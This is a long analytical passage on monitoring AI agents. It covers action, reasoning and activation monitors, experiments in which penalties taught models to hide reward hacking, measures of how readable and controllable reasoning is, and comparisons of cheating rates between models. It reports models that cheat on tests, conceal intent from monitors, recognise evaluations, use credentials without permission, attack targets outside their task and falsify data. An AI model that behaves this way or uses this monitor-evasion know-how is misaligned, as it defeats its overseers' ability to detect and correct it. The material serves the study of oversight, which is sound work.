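An action monitor, usually another language model told what to look for, reads an agent's commands and final outputs. It works best on accidents where the command itself is alarming, such as the one that erased Grigorev's course platform. It has more trouble when a command is harmless in one place and disastrous in another. The PocketOS deletion might have been routine if the storage had held only test data, so a monitor would have needed to know what was in it. An action monitor can catch deliberate concealment only if the actions themselves show some sign of the harm, or if it has enough context to detect that a series of ordinary-looking steps adds up to something nobody asked for.

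A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads the agent's written reasoning, usually along with its actions. It can catch a mistake early if the agent writes down the bad assumption, such as a guess that a deletion will affect only test data. But the agent may not write down an assumption it hasn't noticed making, and then reading the reasoning adds little. The monitor can catch concealment only if the agent's plan appears in the reasoning, in language the monitor can understand.

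The third kind of monitor reads internal activity. As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a warning score. The simplest version computes

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples of good and bad conduct, and *σ* converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Probes take little extra computation because the model has already computed *h*. They can catch accidents that leave an internal trace, such as uncertainty, but not ones like the missed coin in CoinRun, which left none. A probe can catch concealment only if the activations differ between honest and dishonest conduct and its training examples are similar enough to real cases.

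### OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) compared a monitor that read only an agent's actions and outputs with one that also read its reasoning. The researchers were training OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time on programming tasks, and had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, look for reward hacking. The agent had discovered two cheats that worked on almost every task. The researchers could find uses of these cheats afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how many each monitor had missed.

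| What the monitor read | Recall, ending the program early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both cheats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of alerts that were for one of these two cheats. It understates the quality of both monitors, because they were meant to detect any kind of cheating and also caught other kinds. Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. By the earlier calculation, a monitor that reads the reasoning could add up to 1.3 nines of reliability, compared with up to 0.4 for one that doesn't.

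The monitor flagged the test-skipping cheat before the researchers noticed it, and its alerts helped them find and patch flaws in the training tasks. However, the recall figures cover two cheats that were easy to identify in hindsight. The researchers knew of few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they had no systematic way to look for missed ones.

The researchers then tried using a monitor to train a less advanced model not to cheat. The model earned a reward only if its code passed the tests and the monitor, which read its reasoning but not its actions, raised no alarm. The researchers instructed the model not to change the tests, although it was able to. They could tell when it had done so by undoing the changes and rerunning the tests.

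Without the penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, and the monitor's recall approached 100%. With the penalty, the model cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Recall fell to almost zero because the model had largely stopped stating its intent to cheat.

The penalty therefore reduced the immediate problem of bad code but made the remaining cheating much harder to detect. A developer without an independent test for cheating would have seen the alarms stop and might have concluded the problem was solved.

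Baker and colleagues let each model retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised model, and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the other. A developer could in principle stop training before that point, but would need the same independent test to know when to stop.

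### Why the penalty selects for silence

As in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, training favours whatever earns more than the average reward. Suppose a model has three ways to handle a hard task. Honest work passes the tests 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor catches every cheat that the model plans in writing, but only 5% of those it doesn't mention. With these invented figures, the average rewards are:

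| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cheating, without mentioning it | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the model writes out its plans, so training doesn't push it to stop writing them out. The penalty makes silent cheating earn the most. If the model occasionally cheats silently by chance, training will reinforce those attempts, even if the model has no intention to deceive anyone.

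More generally, let *s* be the success rate of honest work and *r* the monitor's recall on silent cheating. If we ignore false alarms, honest work earns *s* and silent cheating earns 1 − *r*, so the penalty favours honesty only if

*r* > 1 − *s*

In the example, the monitor would need to catch more than 70% of silent cheats. On tasks the model can almost never solve honestly, it would need to catch nearly all of them. These figures are only a rough guide, because real training also depends on which behaviour is easier to learn.

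A weaker version of the same selection could happen even without a penalty. If developers patch only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, they leave the ones it misses, and a model may gradually learn to use those. Baker and colleagues had not seen this happen, but thought it needed study. They mainly recommended avoiding strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or more expensive to run, a drawback they call a monitorability tax.

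### Predicting which rewards damage readable reasoning

Rewarding reasoning does not always have this effect, and in some experiments with similar training pressure, the reasoning stayed readable. Google DeepMind's safety team developed a framework to explain the difference, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists this framework among the team's work on monitoring.

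The framework divides the total reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests, and it shapes the computation that produces the result. The reasoning reward depends only on what the model writes in its chain of thought. The two can relate in three ways:

- They conflict if text that earns a high reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. OpenAI's penalty is an example, since the model could get full marks for cheating but not for writing about it.
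- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A model that earns a reward for reasoning in capital letters can still announce, in capitals, that it is going to cheat.
- They are aligned if writing the rewarded text makes the model do computation that improves its output. Rewarding sound steps in a mathematical argument might have this effect.

The coin-flip example shows that a conflict doesn't have to involve cheating. A model has to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the coin's final state. By default, it keeps track in plain words. If training also penalises long reasoning, the model starts abbreviating, and eventually a monitor can't tell for certain what it is reasoning about. A developer might have added the length penalty just to make answers cheaper.

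The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on this task and on one that involved inserting a hidden flaw into code. As the framework predicted, monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Models also learned much less readily from conflicting rewards, which may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment. The framework assumes that the reasoning is readable to begin with and that the model needs it for the task, so it is of little use for tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

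Patching the tasks, as in the experiments on closing loopholes, might keep the model's reasoning readable as well as prevent cheating. If honest work is the only way to pass the tests, the model can describe what it is doing and still satisfy a monitor, so the rewards for passing the tests and satisfying the monitor no longer conflict.

### Why a model might have to think in writing

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations jointly wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which describes written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They recommend monitoring this reasoning in addition to using other methods, and give two reasons why it might reveal an intention to misbehave.

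The first reason is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves through the layers in one direction while the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. The second reason is propensity. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, because they learned from human text.

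Propensity is enough to catch many mistakes and much open cheating, but a model that wanted to avoid detection might overcome it. Necessity would be harder to overcome, but it applies mainly to complicated tasks. In theory, it therefore offers more protection against an elaborate plot than against a quick accident. Sabotaging a long project without anyone noticing probably takes a lot of reasoning, while deleting the wrong storage takes almost none.

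Shah and Farquhar use the same argument to answer critics who say that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it reached its answer. They agree that it does, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitors can't always rely on models needing to write out their reasoning. A model might write down only the harmless part and keep the rest internal, or write in a way that people can't interpret. Some serious harms may not require much reasoning, especially if agents already have extensive access. More capable models can also do more steps internally, so fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

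Korbak and colleagues expect several developments to make models' reasoning less readable. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could move it away from ordinary language, because the rewards depend only on results. Training that shapes the reasoning directly could also make it less readable, and so could training the final answers to look good, since the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing any text.

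They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. But they think a developer could justify supervising the reasoning if this greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only a little. They take no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users might report problems, but showing them the reasoning would also give companies a reason to train it to look presentable.

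### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) was a systematic attempt at such measurement. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, which can be harmless ones. Its 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments, are of three kinds:

- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something about the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
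- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to identify which route the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use properties that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict the property from the model's reasoning or actions.

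The metric is g-mean². The g-mean is a standard statistic, the geometric mean of a monitor's recall and the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Its square is therefore

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.855. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

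Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and outputs. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In one test, however, monitors did very badly at detecting from a model's reasoning whether it was trying to please the user.

OpenAI also checked two of the fears in the joint paper. In two of its large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. To study scale, it trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied about a hundredfold. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore get better monitoring by letting a smaller model reason for longer,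 but this would take more computation and slightly lower capability. The evidence on scale is weak, because OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. It helped less when the monitor saw the model's answer but not the new reasoning behind it. This is another reason to give little weight to the "confession" that Crane obtained from the PocketOS agent.

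These results mostly concern models with no apparent reason to hide their reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI also warns that models may recognise the tests, and that better-behaved models will provide fewer examples of misbehaviour to measure. Tests of harmless properties would still work, but nobody knows how well they predict a monitor's performance on real misconduct. The finding on reinforcement learning may not apply to later models, because OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

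### Monitors of internal activity

Reading internal activity could help if models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is concentrating on safety work with nearer-term benefits. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

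Some internal-activity monitors now outperform monitors that read text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Beam, a large model made by Reflection AI. They trained this probe, which has only about 350,000 weights, on more than a million labelled passages. It updates its score at every token, using a running memory of the conversation. With false alarms limited to at most 5% of a set of challenging harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in separate test conversations. A text monitor that used another large model, Kimi K3, detected 72.7%. The probe slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% in one test, so it is practical to run continuously.

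The probe is meant to detect people using the model to commit cybercrime, and the model helping them. Alfano and colleagues treat deliberate evasion by the model as a separate question. They replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have reduced the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had not been trying to evade this particular probe.

Reward hacking is closer to rogue behaviour. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. The model cheated in only 0.9% of attempts under neutral instructions, so the researchers used instructions that permitted cheating. A monitor that combined internal activity with simple features of the finished files caught 99% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 1% of the other attempts. If it did equally well where only 0.9%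 of attempts were cheats, slightly more than half of its alerts would be false.

Jiang and colleagues also found that training labels affected how well the monitors worked. Some monitors were trained only on cheats that passed the tests, with failed attempts labelled as harmless. On problems where the model could edit the tests, these monitors were often worse than chance at distinguishing attempted cheats from honest work. Monitors trained on all attempts were nearly perfect on the same problems. This is particularly important for rogue behaviour because a failed attempt does no damage and would not appear in an accident log, yet it may be the best early warning a developer gets.

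The researchers then used an internal-activity monitor as a training penalty, much as OpenAI had used a monitor of the reasoning. The model's reward was

*R* − *λψ*

where *R* is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The last column shows how many of the solutions that passed were cheats during the first 120 steps of training.

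| Weight *λ* | Reward for a cheat with *ψ* = 1 | Share of passing solutions that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | −1 | 2–3% |
| 10 | −9 | 1–5% |

A penalty weight of 0.5 hardly helped, because a cheat detected with certainty still earned more than an honest failure, which earned about zero. With the two largest weights, cheating almost disappeared, and honest solutions that passed rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The monitor also remained accurate on the trained model. Unlike in OpenAI's case, the penalty seems to have reduced cheating rather than just made it harder to detect.

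When Jiang and colleagues used a simple text detector as the penalty instead, the outcome resembled OpenAI's. After 240 steps, cheats made up 46% of passing solutions in training, and the detector missed 339 of 344. The internal-activity monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of them. It provided an independent check because it was kept out of training and read internal activity rather than text.

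It is too early to conclude that penalties based on internal activity are safe. The models were small, the training runs were short and the instructions had encouraged the cheating. Jiang and colleagues think that stronger models or longer training might defeat their monitor, and earlier research had shown that models can learn through training to evade such monitors. The monitor also performed unevenly in new settings. On a different set of programming problems, the version that did best in their own tests scored 0.634 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

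### Finding lies without examples of lies

Developers have plenty of examples of accidents and reward hacking, but few of models deliberately working against them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes work when bad examples are scarce, using spam and dishonesty as test cases. When bad examples were very scarce, adding many good ones generally worked better than keeping the numbers equal. Adding bad examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Larger models also needed fewer bad examples. These results make it more feasible to build a probe for rare misconduct, provided the few known cases resemble those the probe needs to detect.

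Many probes look for deception, and some have been nearly perfect in tests. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that these successes all assume the model is lying, so that its output conflicts with what it internally represents as true. A model that pursued a harmful goal without that conflict might not trigger the probe. An agent that mistook a live database for a test copy wouldn't trigger it either. A good deception probe might therefore help against one kind of rogue behaviour but do almost nothing to prevent accidents.

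*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, notes in its review of earlier work that even among lies, probe results vary with the setting and the type of lie. It treats falsifying, concealing and equivocating as separate targets for a probe. It also repeats the warning that a probe's score does not give direct access to what a model believes.

A newer approach translates internal activity into text. Anthropic trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, signs that the model recognised a test appeared more than 5% of the time,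 compared with 4% in ordinary use. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it recognised a test. The margin over the background rate may be small in some evaluations, but the finding matters for every monitor because staged misbehaviour is the main way to measure recall on rogue acts.

Anthropic now bases production monitors on tools that translate internal activity, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google also runs probes in production, mainly against misuse by people.

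### Careless errors and concealment

One objection to all three kinds of monitor is that success against careless errors proves little about deliberate concealment. OpenAI's penalty experiment directly supports this objection. A monitor's recall on the same sort of cheating was close to 100% for one model and close to zero for another, and the models differed only in their training. A developer therefore cannot measure a monitor's recall once and assume it will stay the same.

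Korbak and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that most of the risk may come from people or models trying to evade the monitor, and they suggest testing monitors against teams that try to do so. They also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write its reasoning down.

The necessity argument is a partial answer. Shah and Farquhar say their team confirmed it in experiments where models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. This is better evidence than a low accident rate, because the models in those tests were trying to evade the monitor. However, the experiments covered only the models of the time, and more recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

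Testing a model that may hide its goals is harder still. Shah and Farquhar think a test that could withstand deliberate deception would be hugely valuable, but developing one seems intractable to them. Their team instead takes situations from real use and checks whether a model commits sabotage that would be very unlikely without misaligned goals. They expect this to catch early and clumsy schemers, but probably not very competent ones.

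According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors, often built from a company's own models, are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally. They propose that independent evaluators work inside these companies and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy. Ordinary accident reports can help to check coverage, since an accident that no monitor could have seen reveals a gap. The claim about unauthorised agents needs tests in which something actively tries to stay hidden.

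## Measurements across successive models

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes safety results for the new model and its predecessor. These comparisons can show whether accidents and rogue behaviour become rarer together, and whether the company can still detect the misbehaviour that remains.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as the most capable model it had widely deployed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model mainly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra misbehaved less in nearly every test, but its reasoning gave monitors less evidence of what it was doing.

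### Fewer harmful actions

In one test, the models worked in realistic email, browsing, project-management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the agent should stop and ask the user. Deployed agents receive this policy by default.

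| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Restriction circumvented | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

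Some of the separate rates exceed the overall rate, presumably because not every task allows every kind of harm. OpenAI calls all these outcomes misaligned, but many were probably accidents, since similar items are easy to confuse.

Astra's overall rate was 82% lower than Sol's when neither model had the policy and about 63% lower when both did. The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra's. A developer could therefore have got much of the improvement by giving Sol a written rule, without a new model.

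Other tests come closer to measuring rogue behaviour, because the agent could choose whether to respect a limit it had met or should have recognised.

| Behaviour | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an AI reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
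| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. It designed the third after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but OpenAI created no training tasks to imitate the third test. These results are therefore better evidence than Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate, which Anthropic measured on dilemmas much like the model's training examples. They suggest that penalising cheating in some tasks can teach a model to respect limits in others.

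These results don't show that Astra always respects limits. The third test had only two planted targets, and OpenAI warns against reading much into a rate of zero. The UK's AISI found less reassuring behaviour in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

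Astra often reasoned about whether a target was within the scope of its task, then attacked it anyway. That looks like rogue behaviour, not an accident. But Astra also frequently suspected that the environment was a simulation, and AISI did not yet know how much this affected its choices.

Astra was also more robust to hostile inputs. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gave attackers up to 15 attempts at each prompt injection scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. In separate tests of harmful requests, Astra resisted attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This is encouraging because the Go programs' defences had failed against new opponents. However, the attackers in these tests were not Astra itself.

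### Simulated everyday work

OpenAI also tried to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had both models continue from the same point. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

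The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations at severity 3, compared with 73 of Sol's, and none at severity 4. Astra therefore had about 3.2 nines of reliability on this measure and Sol about 2.9. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

The monitor flagged Astra more often for one kind of misbehaviour, searching for login credentials. In one case, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking permission. The PocketOS agent had also used a key it found outside its task, so a general fall in misbehaviour may not protect a company whose main weakness is poorly secured keys.

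The flag counts have another limitation. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, so the monitor may have missed more if Astra wrote less about what it was doing. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, it would have raised 34 flags for Astra even if both models had misbehaved equally often. It seems unlikely that recall fell far enough to explain the whole improvement, especially since Astra also did better in tests that directly counted its actions. But the true improvement could be smaller than the 53% fall in flags.

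The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't exclude tasks where a model recognised a test but didn't write that down. Anthropic had detected such unwritten awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6.

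### Less evidence in the reasoning

OpenAI measured monitorability with the tests it had introduced in 2025, in which a monitor tries to infer something about a model's behaviour. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both.

When given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. It also generally did worse when given everything. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Sometimes Astra wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, but not in every test. In one test based on health questions, a planted change influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change.

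On programming tasks that had no honest solution, Astra tended to describe a cheat as a normal way of organising the code, whereas Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this proves deliberate concealment, but descriptions like Astra's could mislead a monitor whether or not they were meant to.

The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when given only their actions and outputs. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another test, however, Astra scored higher because it hid forbidden behaviour more clumsily, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide it.

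Losing readable reasoning matters more for rogue behaviour than for accidents. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without it. But if a model deliberately does badly on an important test, its actions may look the same as in an honest failure. The reasoning might be the only ordinary record that distinguishes the two.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's evaluations suggest that the tasks it can manage this way, measured by the time a person would need, may be about ten times longer than before. This weakens the argument from necessity, which holds that models must write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but a model that can manage without written reasoning may also skip it when reasoning is switched on.

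A model could become better behaved and also leave more misbehaviour undetected. If *q* is the rate of bad acts and *r* is the monitor's recall, reviewers see *qr* and miss *q*(1 − *r*). The calculation below uses invented recall figures and a fall in bad acts similar to the fall in Astra's serious flags.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad acts per million sessions | 1,000 | 470 |
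| Recall | 95% | 85% |
| Acts flagged | 950 | about 400 |
| Acts missed | 50 | about 70 |

Flags fall by 58%, while missed acts rise by about 40%. The newer model leaves fewer missed acts only if recall stays above about 89%. The company is probably still better off with the newer model if the missed acts are accidents that customers will report, but not if they are successfully concealed.

### Control over the chain of thought

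Researchers also measure chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this. The test consists of more than 13,000 problems from established benchmarks, each with an added instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model may have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain relevant words or add a given word to every sentence. The model's score is the share of cases in which its reasoning follows the instruction.

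Low scores are good news for monitoring because a model that can't follow an instruction to keep its reasoning in lowercase while solving a problem probably can't disguise a plan in it either. None of the 13 models OpenAI tested obeyed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noticed that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them their reasoning was being monitored raised their scores only slightly.

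Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but longer reasoning and further training reduced that control. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, one Olmo model's controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being, but didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It started reporting the measure for each new leading model as an early warning.

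GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its reasoning was a warning sign. Because short reasoning is easier to control, OpenAI compared models on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about how to reason in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra could alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation and still get the right answer. When asked a factual question and told to think about something else, it described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly.

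Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so the second example is less alarming than it might seem. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Controllability also measures ability, not inclination. A model scores well on the test by doing what the user asks, which is usually desirable. Better instruction-following might prevent some accidents, but the same skill would help a model that tried to mislead a monitor.

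The choice of models also matters. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, still stronger in October than that of any current model. Nobody knew about this control when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

OpenAI also tested deliberate evasion by instructing Astra to sabotage work without triggering the monitors. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. Astra almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor with access to both, but it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alarm in OpenAI's production system.

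### OpenAI's explanation and the doubts about it

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so well. It is fairly confident that no significant part of training directly graded the reasoning and that architectural changes aren't responsible. Direct grading would have been the obvious explanation after OpenAI's 2025 penalty experiment. Controllability rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Unlike in earlier models, controllability increased particularly during Astra's reinforcement learning. The Olmo result showed the opposite trend, so developers can't assume that a reassuring trend in one generation will continue in the next.

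OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that a model's alignment is the main protection against harm and that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It sees monitoring as an additional layer of protection and a way to learn how models behave, and it extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It acknowledges that if monitorability keeps falling like this, it would probably soon be much less confident that its present systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

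This argument depends on how far alignment tests can be trusted. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. But across Apollo's tests, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

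Journalists were also doubtful. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had promised more monitoring of Astra's reasoning to contain misaligned actions, but found the system card "not reassuring on that front". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had warned of "unchecked alien intelligence".

Gizmodo's criticism is fair for monitoring of reasoning, but OpenAI's production monitor also reads actions, which should help at least against accidents and clumsy misconduct.

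### Google's accidental penalty

OpenAI says it avoided penalising Astra's reasoning, but a developer can penalise reasoning by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

Cheng quotes results in which words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

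If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed hacks would fall only from about 89 to about 80. A developer who judged progress by how often suspicious words appeared would see a large improvement, even though hacking had increased and silent hacking had quadrupled.

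Google also examined a comparable run from after the scoring process had lost access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because models can learn to hack without any penalty, as in the Countdown-Code experiment. But the penalty didn't prevent that rise, whereas the one in OpenAI's 2025 experiment reduced cheating.

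### Differences between products

Companies choose their own tests, so comparing different companies' models requires an outside tester. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan keeps its items private so that developers can't train on them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

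The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with others reported in Ukrainian by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
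| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's name is a poor guide to any one of its products. At least on tasks like these, a customer who chose a different model could prevent more bad work than many of the available safeguards would.

Gray Swan classifies cheating as loss of control, one of its catastrophic risk categories, but the test also covers accidents and overeager behaviour. In one example, Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was using and finished without reporting it. This could be a careless mistake or a knowing violation, depending on whether the agent realised the item was in use.

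*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article about the tracker, suggests in its headline that such cheating predicts worse conduct when more is at stake. The experiments on reward hacking give this some support, since some models that learned to cheat became more misaligned elsewhere, but others barely changed. Little cheating on ordinary tasks is even weaker evidence that a model will behave well when it could gain by concealment.

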